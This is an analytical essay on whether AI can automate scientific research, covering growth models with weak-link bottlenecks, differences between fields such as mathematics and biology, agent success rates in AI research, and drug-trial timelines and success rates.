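The limit depends heavily on θ, whose value is uncertain. When infinitely cheap machines do 90% of research, its speed can increase by a factor of at most 1,000 if θ is −0.5, 100 if it is −1, and 27 if it is −2.3. In Benjamin Jones's present-day example, a tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over slightly more than half of human tasks if θ is −1, and about 70% if it is −2.3. He suggests measuring θ with AI benchmarks. For example, PaperBench breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316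 individually gradable tasks. Experimenters could vary the effort put into some tasks and see how much the whole replication improves.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Charles Jones and Tonetti use the economy's past to simulate its future, with σ at 0.3. In their model, firms hand a task to machines once machines can do it more cheaply than people. New ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks. This raises output, and a fixed share of output pays for research that produces more ideas. The loop slows because ideas get harder to find and because the remaining human tasks, which economists call weak links, hold back everything else. The model uses one process of automation for both goods and ideas, so research cannot be automated ahead of the rest of the economy.

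To estimate how much work had been automated since 1950, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each had been automated at different dates. ChatGPT estimated that the automated share of tasks in American private business was 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Combining these figures with official statistics, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth if no new tasks had been automated after 1950. This supports Benjamin Jones's view that extending automation to new tasks matters more than improving existing machines.

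In a January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key weak link in their own results. In the March version, they tested what would happen if the true automation rate were half as high, and the 3.6 percentage points fell to 0.1.

Their forecasts have also moved between versions. In January, output was only 4% above its previous trend after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a February talk in which the weak links delayed explosive growth by 75 years. The March version has two scenarios:

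- If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person is 13% above trend in 2060, and annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

The model no longer describes anything real once income becomes infinite, but growth would be extremely fast before that. In slides for a talk in May, Charles Jones raised the earlier figure of 13% to 15%, apparently for the same year. The fastest scenario in the slides reached growth of 13% a year.

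Both scenarios have the same elasticity of substitution, but machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people in one and 9.5 points faster in the other. Weak links slow the acceleration in both, but the difference in how fast machines improve determines whether it takes decades or more than a century.

Jones and Tonetti also do a simpler calculation of how much GDP would rise if machines did all cognitive work infinitely well. In March they got 18%. Agrawal and colleagues quote an earlier figure of 50% from Charles Jones, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports 19% from Jones's article that summer. The 50% follows from σ = 0.5 and the 18% from σ = 0.3, both with cognitive labour as a third of the economy. The 19% treats cognitive labour as half of the economy's inputs, which implies a lower σ of about 0.2.

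All of these calculations hold the rest of the economy fixed, so they assume that people replaced by AI do no other work. If all of these people moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the existing workers, the 18% would become about 48%. That is optimistic, since many accountants, for example, would not make good electricians, but assuming that everyone replaced stays idle seems too pessimistic.

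### Replies to the weak-links argument

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) complains that a growth economist would have recognised every part of this model ten years ago. He thinks the model is a good account of past automation but is unlikely to persuade people who expect AI to be different.

One of his objections is that innovation in the model improves all tasks by a common rule, while real inventors have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding everyone up. If every battery laboratory is waiting for its technician to press pellets, somebody will try to sell laboratories a robot for the job. The objection works well for tasks that people still do because nobody had much reason to automate them, but it is less convincing for tasks that have resisted automation for decades despite high wages. Jones and Tonetti's historical record already includes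 inventors' efforts to replace expensive labour, and they assume that machines have tended to take over the tasks with the highest labour costs first.

Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model. AI already behaves rather like an extra employee in software engineering, and investment could increase the number of such employees much faster than the human population grows. Wherever they could do the work, they would relieve the shortage of slowly improving human labour and, in Benjamin Jones's terms, raise the automated share. Having more of them makes little difference to tasks they can't do. For example, a million digital chemists could not load one pellet into a machine without a robot or a technician. Coey's suggestion is therefore a reason to expect automation to spread widely, but the tasks left unautomated would still be a bottleneck.

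The model also treats people and machines as alternatives at each task, although they often work together. Coey points out that AI might make people more productive at the tasks that slow research down. If AI advice let the chemist and technician work twice as fast, the battery laboratory's ceiling would rise from 2.5 to 5, even if neither was replaced.

He also argues that AI may change numbers that the model holds constant, such as how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The March version is sensitive to such changes. In it, growth explodes if the strength of the loop from ideas to automation and back exceeds 1. The strength is 0.95 in the scenario that continues historical patterns, and raising the parameter for the difficulty of finding ideas from −2 to about −1.8 would push it past 1. The explosion might still arrive slowly. In the computer-industry scenario, the strength is about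 2, and the weak links still take about 40 years to disappear.

Coey also objects that the model has only one stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI research that improves AI before it improves anything else. He admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. A month later, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) presented a model in which research in one sector can speed up research in others. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as task automation advanced fast enough. Jones and Tonetti would presumably doubt that this condition holds, since they find that machines have historically taken over only about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year.

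Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the relevance of that history. The post predicts that robots will match typical human workers around the end of this decade and that economic growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, the elasticity of substitution stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link.

When machines do every task, the speed-up equals C, as the bottom row of the table shows, but C itself depends on θ because θ affects how the machines' productivities are averaged. If machines do half the tasks at a ten-thousandth of the human cost and the other half at the same cost as people, then with θ = −1, C is only about 3.9. Similarly, if a robot pressed pellets no faster or more cheaply than the technician, it would hold up the battery laboratory just as much.

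## Differences between scientific fields

The battery laboratory has to wait for a technician because its work involves powders and pellets. A mathematician doesn't need to handle materials, while an ecologist who studies how forests recover from fire may have to wait decades for one to regrow. If different things hold up different fields, AI will automate them at different times, and there may be no single year in which it automates science. Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* advises caution about generalising because AI is affecting every field differently.

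### Cost, speed, data and checking

Much of the difference between fields comes from how much a test costs, how soon the result arrives, how much data exists, and whether a machine can check the answer. These properties limit how fast anyone can do research in a field and how well developers can train an AI to do it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score, so developers need a way to score the attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction.

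The table gives a rough comparison of six fields.

| Field | Cost of a test | Speed of feedback | Available data | Can a machine check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Very low | Often seconds | Centuries of proofs | Yes, once someone has stated the problem in code |
| AI research | Computing time, cheap for small tests and very expensive for large ones | Minutes to months | Plentiful | Often, but not whether a research direction is worth pursuing |
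| Structural biology | Up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for one protein | Up to years | Decades of measured structures | Yes, where a measured structure exists |
| Laboratory biology | Moderate | Days to months | Large but noisy | It can read the instruments, but not settle what the result means |
| Clinical medicine | Very high | Often years | Scattered and private | No, because people must weigh benefits against harms |
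| Ecology and geology | From a short walk to an ocean expedition | Sometimes longer than a career | Patchy | Rarely |

Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, is an exception because AI transformed part of it early even though its experiments are slow and expensive. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026), who runs the science programme at Google DeepMind, explains why AlphaFold's developers there thought that predicting a protein's shape suited AI. There were too many possible shapes to search by ordinary computation, but the goal was measurable and biologists had already worked out many structures. The first AlphaFold led the field in 2018 but was not accurate enough for scientists to use. Its successor essentially solved the problem in 2020, and a public database now holds predictions for more than 200 million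 proteins.

Karthik Duraisamy, an engineer at the University of Michigan, guesses in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) that the data took about 100,000 years of doctoral students' labour to produce. He also points out that AI has become very good at short-term weather forecasting after more than 50 years of work on simulators and on combining sensor readings. Weather forecasters also learn within days whether they were right, while geologists who study the planet over millions of years don't get such quick feedback. So a field can move from the slow group to the fast one, but people may first have to spend decades collecting data.

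More data doesn't always help. Agrawal and colleagues contrast "data-rich biology" with "anomaly-sparse physics". Physicists can record enormous numbers of particle collisions, but if nearly all of them agree with existing theory, they do little to help an AI find a new question.

### Mathematics in 2026, and everything else

Mathematics scores best on all four properties, and its results in 2026 were extraordinary. Jedlička describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and checked its proofs in Lean. He says the approach also extends to optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best choice under constraints. A general-purpose OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, in geometry, by connecting it to algebraic number theory. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question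 about the equations of fluid flow. Williams reports that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger result on 20 November, but that hardly anybody noticed because Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

The speed of the checking is almost as striking as the proof. It took about a day. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one that Riemann had in mind, as Yates notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). That takes expertise, but the statement is short and the proof is enormous, so the computer does nearly all of the checking. (Whether a proof that nobody can read counts as knowledge is a separate dispute.)

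Biology has nothing comparable. Most of the successes in Jedlička's survey of the life sciences come from experiments in laboratory dishes. Google's Co-Scientist, a team of AI agents, suggested existing drugs for a type of leukaemia, and some of them worked on cells. One of the more advanced cases is a treatment for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease that causes growths in the gut and often leads to cancer. The company Recursion found it using AI and robotic experiments, and it has reached trials that test safety and give early signs of whether a drug works. Ecology and geology are not among the survey's four groups of disciplines. The survey is selective, so their absence doesn't prove that AI has achieved nothing there, but it suggests that neither field has a famous result.

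Materials science is somewhere in between. Kohli reports that GNoME, another Google DeepMind system, predicted 380,000 stable new materials, including more than 500 that might conduct lithium ions. He says somebody still has to make and test the most promising ones. At the invented figure of 30 working days of sample handling per study, the battery laboratory would need 15,000 working days to get through 500 candidates one at a time, or 60 years at 250 working days a year.

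A proof is finished once it passes the checker, but a drug that works in a dish still needs years of trials, however well an AI chose it. The contrast therefore doesn't show that AI is worse at biology than at mathematics. It also didn't arise because mathematicians were more enthusiastic about AI. Jedlička cites estimates from September 2024 that AI had helped to write up to 22% of published work in computer science but only around 9% in mathematics.

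How easily AI can automate research on fluid flow depends on the question a field asks. The Navier–Stokes problem has a precise statement, so an AI could work on it and a computer could check the answer. Duraisamy studies turbulence, which the same equations describe, and he says that in his field "even the goal is unclear". An engineer might want a simulation that is accurate enough, fast enough to run, and reliable for wings that nobody has built yet, and no proof checker can decide how to trade these off. In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (2025), he adds that AI systems are hampered by their separation from experimental reality, which is a serious handicap in designing a wing but hardly matters in proving a theorem about the equations.

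### Unevenness within AI research

A forecaster could respond by giving each field its own date, but abilities are uneven inside a field too. The best figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the details:

| Research work at OpenAI | Estimated share that agents completed unaided |
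|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to mid-October |
| Writing code that runs and serves finished models | 25%, August to mid-October |

If a project needed one piece of monitoring code and one piece of serving code, and success at each were independent, agents would complete both without help only about 20% of the time. Under a milestone that required 75% success, a forecaster would judge AI research to be automated or hardly begun, depending on which of the two tasks they looked at.

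The gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents do better when answers are easier to check. Engineers can test serving code by running and timing it, while a person watching a training run often has to judge whether something looks odd, so agents should do better at the code. Researchers may hand over harder coding jobs than monitoring jobs, which could explain the gap. OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed what they assigned to agents between March and October, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. The trend is still hard to dismiss, because success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

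Judgement remains a weakness. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on coding and on open-ended work, including designing new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the agents' successes at OpenAI on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, in figures that ran to July. These are fairly recent failures in the field that AI companies understand best and have most reason to automate.

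### Duraisamy's estimates after a year

In November 2025 Duraisamy tried to put numbers on the differences between fields. He divided the things that slow research down into five groups: deep thinking, routine work, experiments and data, infrastructure and money, and checking and regulation. He expected AI to relieve mainly the thinking and the routine work, with some help on experiments and checking. He then guessed what share of each field's difficulties AI could address, and used Amdahl's law to find the largest possible speed-up:

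- In pure mathematics the share was perhaps 90%, which gives a speed-up of 10.
- In commercial aviation it was perhaps 30%, which gives about 1.4.
- For drugs and materials he gave no number, but he expected years of synthesis and testing to remain after AI had designed a candidate in hours.

Duraisamy offers these estimates as a way to think about the problem and concedes that the shares could change as AI improves. The ceiling is also much more sensitive to errors in the share when the share is high. Raising the share for mathematics from 90% to 95% would double the ceiling from 10 to 20, while the same five-point increase in aviation would raise it only from 1.43 to 1.54.

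He wrote that mathematics would not be "solved in 2026", though AI might completely transform the way people do it within a couple of years. Mathematicians still have open problems, so he was right about the first part. But he also thought that systems such as AlphaProof had a long way to go, and within about a year AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The 90% figure now looks too low for the work of finding and checking proofs. It may not be too low for mathematics as a whole, because people still choose many of the problems, and somebody has to explain a proof before others can build on its ideas. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls the Riemann proof unreadable to humans. If AI keeps producing proofs like that, explaining them could become most of the work left for mathematicians.

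We can infer almost nothing about the aviation estimate from the year's theorems. Manufacturers must still build prototypes, test-fly them for thousands of hours, persuade regulators and set up production lines. Airlines must then replace fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so even 1.4 would be a major change for the industry.

Duraisamy gave no number for drugs, which would have helped in assessing Amodei's prediction of a tenfold speed-up in biology and medicine. Under Amdahl's law, AI can speed up a field tenfold only if it addresses at least 90% of what slows the field down. Amodei's prediction therefore requires biology to be about as open to AI as Duraisamy thought mathematics was. Benjamin Jones's formula sets a less strict requirement, but only for work that a laboratory can speed up by moving money and people around.

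### Adding up unequal fields

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI makes structural biology 100 times faster, laboratory biology 3 times faster and clinical medicine 1.2 times faster. How much faster is science as a whole?

The plain average is (100 + 3 + 1.2)/3, or about 35. The median is 3. The harmonic mean, which gives slow fields the most weight, is 3/(1/100 + 1/3 + 1/1.2), or about 2.5. If the milestone is science becoming ten times faster, the plain average meets it but the median and harmonic mean do not.

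None of these averages is correct for every purpose. The plain average is reasonable if each field's discoveries are valuable on their own and a very good year in one field makes up for a dull year in another. But it is very sensitive to the fastest field. If structural biology became 1,000 times faster instead of 100, the average would jump to about 335 with no change in the other two fields. The median instead measures the speedup in a typical field.

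A cure usually needs several fields in sequence. Jedlička gives an example from malaria research. Scientists wanted the shape of a protein that the parasite needs to develop inside mosquitoes, and leading experimental methods had failed to find it. They found it by combining experiments with AlphaFold2's predictions. The structure can now guide vaccine design, but biologists have to make the vaccine and doctors have to test it.

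If each of the three fields originally took ten years, the whole path took 30. With the invented speed-ups, structural biology takes about five weeks, laboratory biology 3.3 years and clinical medicine 8.3 years. The total is 11.8 years, so the cure arrives 2.5 times faster, which matches the harmonic mean. That match depends on the equal ten-year stages. The answer changes a lot if the years fall differently:

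| Original years in structural biology, laboratory biology and clinical medicine | New total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 11.8 years | 2.5 |
| 28, 1, 1 | 1.4 years | 21 |
| 1, 9, 20 | 19.7 years | 1.5 |

Speeding up a field therefore saves a lot of time only while that field is the bottleneck. In the first row, making structural biology infinitely fast would save only another five weeks, while doubling the new speed of clinical medicine would cut the total to 7.6 years.

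The calculation leaves out one important benefit. Better structures and laboratory work might produce better vaccines, so that fewer fail in patients. If the ten clinical years used to consist of two five-year attempts, and now the first one works, clinical medicine takes 4.2 years instead of 8.3. The total is again 7.6 years, though no trial is shorter than before. Defenders of the milestone should emphasize this benefit more, because it means that progress in a fast field can help a slow one.

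### Milestones for some fields and not others

Defenders can give up the single date but keep the idea of a milestone, most easily by naming a separate one for each field. OpenAI already does this for AI research, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a more precise version. Its "Superhuman AI Researcher", described in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), arrives roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. This definition avoids arguments over what percentage of tasks AI can do, and it would work well for a mathematics department. It would be harder to apply to a hospital, where trials need patients and the law may require doctors.

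Separate milestones for each field solve much of the problem of defining automated science, though "AI research" and "structural biology" each still cover very different jobs. Kohli says that biologists' questions about how proteins move and what they do remain open, so even the field that AlphaFold changed has no obvious end point. The drawback of separate milestones is that a list of dates isn't enough to predict when a cure will come. A forecaster also has to know which fields the cure needs and how long each one takes.

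Choosing a set of fields deals with this directly. Karnofsky's short list, which runs from computers and solar panels to space probes, is one such set, and a delay in medicine or ecology wouldn't affect it. But the milestone is then reached only when the slowest necessary field in the set is automated. His fields avoid some of aviation's problems, such as retraining pilots, but they still need prototypes, supply chains and factories. A set chosen to start explosive growth will give a different date from one chosen to cure malaria, and both should have a more specific name than "automated science".

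The most ambitious reply is that only AI research matters, because better AI will then unlock progress in the other fields. There is now real evidence for the first half of this argument. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They now think that their Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. He regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which makes this the hardest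 part of the case for outsiders to assess.

AI has also begun to unlock progress in mathematics, where general-purpose models have solved problems that specialists could not. In other fields, the effect depends on what slows research in the field. Suppose that much better AI made structural biology 1,000 times faster and doubled the speed-up in laboratory biology from 3 times to 6 times, but left the speed-up in clinical medicine at 1.2 times. The 30-year path to a cure would then take 10 years instead of 11.8. To shorten it much further, the AI would have to find treatments that fail less often or change how people run the slow experiments.

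## Physical experiments as the limiting step

In that example, far better AI brought the cure forward by less than two years, because patients still had to take the treatment and doctors had to wait for the results. Some critics think most of science works this way. They argue that researchers already have more good ideas than they can test, so a machine that produces more ideas mainly adds to the number waiting to be tested.

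### Kelly on "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made an early version of this argument in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. He argues that "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared, whereas the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects such an AI to transform everything almost at once. Kelly was replying to a scenario in which the AI works out within hours how artificial proteins fold, orders some from a laboratory and has a working nanomachine a few days later.

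Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism." He argues that nobody can discover how a cell ages by reading everything ever written about cells, because the necessary facts aren't there. Finding them requires experiments, which take days, months or years on living things. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers have to check the simulation against real cells.

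Part of the scenario that Kelly mocked has since come true. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins by computation, though only after learning from decades of measurements. As with CRISPR, existing data can contain a great deal that nobody has noticed, and Kelly goes too far when he says that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn "nothing new" without a collider. (In a later restatement, The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that persistence often beats brilliance in science. That is probably true, but it's an odd thing to hold against machines, which don't get bored.)

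Kelly's argument is strong against the idea that a singularity could happen over a weekend, but much weaker against the idea that AI could make discovery ten times faster. Kelly himself hoped that AI would speed up discovery significantly.

### Amodei's five limits

Amodei agrees with Kelly's point about the weekend. He compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, because hiring more pilots does little good once every plane has one. He then lists five things that could similarly limit the benefit of more intelligence.

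- Speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and chemical reactions run at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones finish. Growing cells can take weeks, animal studies months, and studies of people years or decades.
- Need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might be little better off, except perhaps at getting a bigger accelerator built.
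- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors of measurement grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely makes a forecast last only about ten days longer.
- Constraints from humans. The law requires clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
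- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a certain minimum of energy.

In biology, he expects speed, data and complexity to matter most, with human constraints joining them once a drug reaches patients.

With this list, Amodei concedes most of the sceptics' argument, but he disagrees with them about how long the limits will last. He expects AI to find ways round most of them, for example by developing cell tests to replace animal tests, and he treats only the physical laws as absolute. Drug development is a good place to look for evidence of how quickly the other limits could be overcome, because the industry keeps detailed records of its delays and failures.

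### How long drugs take and how often they fail

Before a drug reaches people, researchers have to choose a target in the body, usually a protein, and find a molecule that acts on it. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, says this early work traditionally takes two and a half to four years. Santoro (2026) puts it at four to six years.

Trials in people take much longer. IQVIA (2026), which runs trials for drug companies, gives a median of 10 years for clinical development in 2025. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) gives 8.9 years for 2024.

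Most drugs that enter trials never reach the market. The table compares an industry study of 2006–2015, summarised in *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*, with a larger study by Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*. The average costs come from Santoro.

| Stage | What it tests | Average cost of a trial | Success rate, 2006–2015 study | Success rate, Wong and colleagues |
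|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Safety in a small group | $4 million | 63% | 66% |
| Phase II | Whether the drug works in patients | $13 million | 31% | 58% |
| Phase III and approval | Whether the benefit holds up in a large trial | $20 million, often far more | 50% | 59% |
| All phases | | | 9.6% | 13.8% |

The two studies differ mainly on Phase II. If a drug has records for Phase I and Phase III but not Phase II, Wong and colleagues assume that it passed Phase II, which raises their rate for that phase. Their three phase rates multiply to more than the overall 13.8% because drugs still in later trials count as having passed the earlier ones but don't count towards the overall figure. Approval rates also vary widely between diseases. Wong and colleagues found that 3.4% of cancer programmes ended in approval, compared with 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases.

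Biology accounts for only part of the ten years. Applied Clinical Trials reports that companies took 16.3 months to enrol patients in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. The gaps between trials also grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Companies spend those gaps making decisions and reallocating staff and money, which AI could plausibly speed up.

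In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It managed this by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping vets on standby. Blekhman reasonably takes this as evidence that AI isn't what makes science faster, but it also suggests that people can remove some of the delays that critics attribute to the physical world.

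### Waiting time, volume and success rate

If a drug needs four years of work before human trials and seven years afterwards, AI that did the early work instantly would cut the wait from 11 years to 7, or by 36%. With IQVIA's figure of ten years for trials, the wait would fall from 14 years to 10, or by 29%. Improvements in the early stages could shorten the wait further only if they also changed what happens in the trials.

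AI could instead leave the timetable alone and raise the share of drugs that survive their trials from 10% to 20%. No single drug would arrive sooner, but the same trials would produce twice as many. For an industry that starts trials of 100 drugs a year, the possibilities look like this:

| Change | Years from start to approval | Drugs approved per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 |
| AI does the early work instantly | 7 | 10 |
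| Twice as many drugs enter trials | 11 | 20 |
| Twice as large a share succeeds | 11 | 20 |

People tend to describe all of these improvements as "speeding up drug discovery". A patient with a fatal disease may care most about the wait, but someone forecasting the total effect on health should care more about the number of drugs. Faster early work doesn't change that number unless researchers use the saved time to start more projects.

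Doubling the number of clinical trials is much harder than doubling their success rate. It takes twice as many patients and roughly twice as much money, and companies already struggle to enroll enough patients in their current trials. Raising the success rate requires no additional patients. It also shortens the wait for the first good treatment of a disease, which takes ten attempts on average at a 10% success rate and five at 20%.

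### Why a better test can beat more compounds

Sceptics have a strong precedent in drug development, where researchers have already tried increasing output. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) report that chemists became perhaps 800 times more productive at making drug-like molecules in the 1980s and 1990s, and that DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster from the 1970s onwards. Yet the cost of developing a new drug, adjusted for inflation, rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010.

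Scannell and Bosley's explanation centres on predictive validity, which is how closely a test's ranking of drugs matches how they would eventually rank in people. The test might be a dish of cells, a sick mouse or an experienced chemist's hunch. They measure predictive validity as a correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means one no better than chance.

In their model, every candidate has a score on the laboratory test and a true quality that only human trials reveal, and both follow a bell curve. Suppose that a company screens a large library and keeps the top 1 in 1,000. On average, these score 3.37 standard deviations above the mean on the test. To get their average true quality, multiply by the correlation:

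- With a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.68 standard deviations above the mean.
- If the company screens ten times as many compounds and keeps the top 1 in 10,000, it rises to 1.98.
- If the company instead raises the correlation to 0.6 and screens no more than before, it rises to 2.02.

A slightly better test is more useful than ten times as much screening. Scannell and Bosley find the same pattern when they count correct decisions, and in some cases a change of 0.1 in a test's correlation outweighs a hundredfold change in volume. In one comparison, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 needs 14 candidates for each good drug it finds, while three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, need 70.

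They suspect that the industry's tests have become less predictive on average. Where a test predicts human responses well, researchers find good drugs and move on, which leaves them working on diseases whose tests predict badly. This hypothesis is hard to check because companies seldom know how well their own tests correlate with human responses, since they see human results only for the few drugs they try in people.

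In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, Albergotti (2026) predicts that AI and robots will industrialise trial and error in biology until the breakthroughs arrive. That could work well where tests are good at predicting which drugs work, but where the correlation is close to zero, using a million more experiments to choose drugs would be hardly better than choosing at random.

Speeding up experiments can make them worse tests, because a faster experiment may predict less. A commenter on Blekhman's essay notes that Robin, the AI system that found a candidate treatment for an eye disease, proposed experiments on cells taken from eye tissue. The laboratory used a standard cell line instead because it was quicker and easier to get, which may have been a sensible choice.

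### Rentosertib's eleven years

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the drug that has come furthest with AI involved from the beginning. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports that Insilico identified the target, a protein called TNIK, at the end of 2019. One of the company's AI systems picked it out from data on diseased tissue, and another helped design a molecule to block it.

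Insilico Medicine reported results from a Phase IIa trial, an early test of whether the drug works, in 71 patients across China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because each of the four groups had only about 18 patients and the trial's main purpose was to check safety.

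Insilico announced the Phase III trial in July 2026. The first patient took the drug on 9 September, as the company reported in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (2026). Insilico plans to enrol 320 patients, treat them for 52 weeks and compare the drug with a placebo. It expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028, to have initial results by December 2029 and, if all goes well, to win approval by September 2030, almost 11 years after it found the target.

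Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says the company's record times for getting from nothing to a drug candidate are 9 to 18 months, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic." Finding 320 patients for a trial of rentosertib should take 26 months, longer than designing the drug. Even if the AI had designed it in an afternoon, the same timetable would put approval in 2029.

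### How AI-discovered drugs have fared

One drug can't establish a success rate. In the best-known count, Jayatunga and colleagues followed drugs from more than 100 AI-based companies. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 drugs passed Phase I (about 87%), but only 4 of 10 passed Phase II.

The usual interpretation is that AI has learned to make good molecules but not to choose good targets. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* supports this interpretation, explaining that Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule behaves well in the body, while Phase II tests whether hitting the target helps the patient. A model can learn a lot of chemistry from existing data, but nobody knows enough about most diseases to teach it which proteins matter.

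These numbers barely support the interpretation, though it may be right. With only ten drugs, the 95% confidence interval for the Phase II success rate runs from about 12% to 74%, so AI could have halved the usual rate or nearly doubled it. The Phase I interval, 68% to 97%, is above the 66% that Wong and colleagues found overall, but it includes the 76% they found when they counted only the main disease each drug was meant to treat. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* adds a criticism from Bender and colleagues that many AI companies work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

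Newer figures show a similar pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, gives a Phase I success rate of 75% for AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies, well above that of similar programmes without AI. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few drugs had finished Phase III to compare. Roland reasonably treats the Phase II result as evidence in AI's favour, because more drugs should have failed at that stage if AI had merely pushed weak ones through Phase I. The sample is again small, though, and industry-wide success rates haven't changed.

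Raising the Phase I success rate has a limited effect on a drug's overall chances. At the rates in the 2006–2015 study, 9.6% of drugs get through all the trials. If none failed Phase I, 15.2% would. Doubling the Phase II success rate would raise the total to about 19%. Santoro cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI raises a drug's overall chances from 5–10% to 9–18%, and describes the gain as modest. A doubling would be excellent news for the industry, but the estimate depends on a low historical rate for Phase I. If 63% of ordinary drugs pass Phase I, a pass rate of 87% for AI drugs improves the overall odds by only about 40%.

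All of these results also come from older AI systems. Insilico chose rentosertib's target before AlphaFold2 existed, and the drugs in Jayatunga's count had entered trials by 2023. Today's AI may choose targets much better, but Phase II results won't show whether it does for several years, because testing it requires the same slow trials that hold back drug development.

### Hassabis and Lowe

Demis Hassabis runs both Google DeepMind and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. In Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025), he says he would like the time needed to discover a drug to fall from years to months within the next couple of years, and perhaps further.

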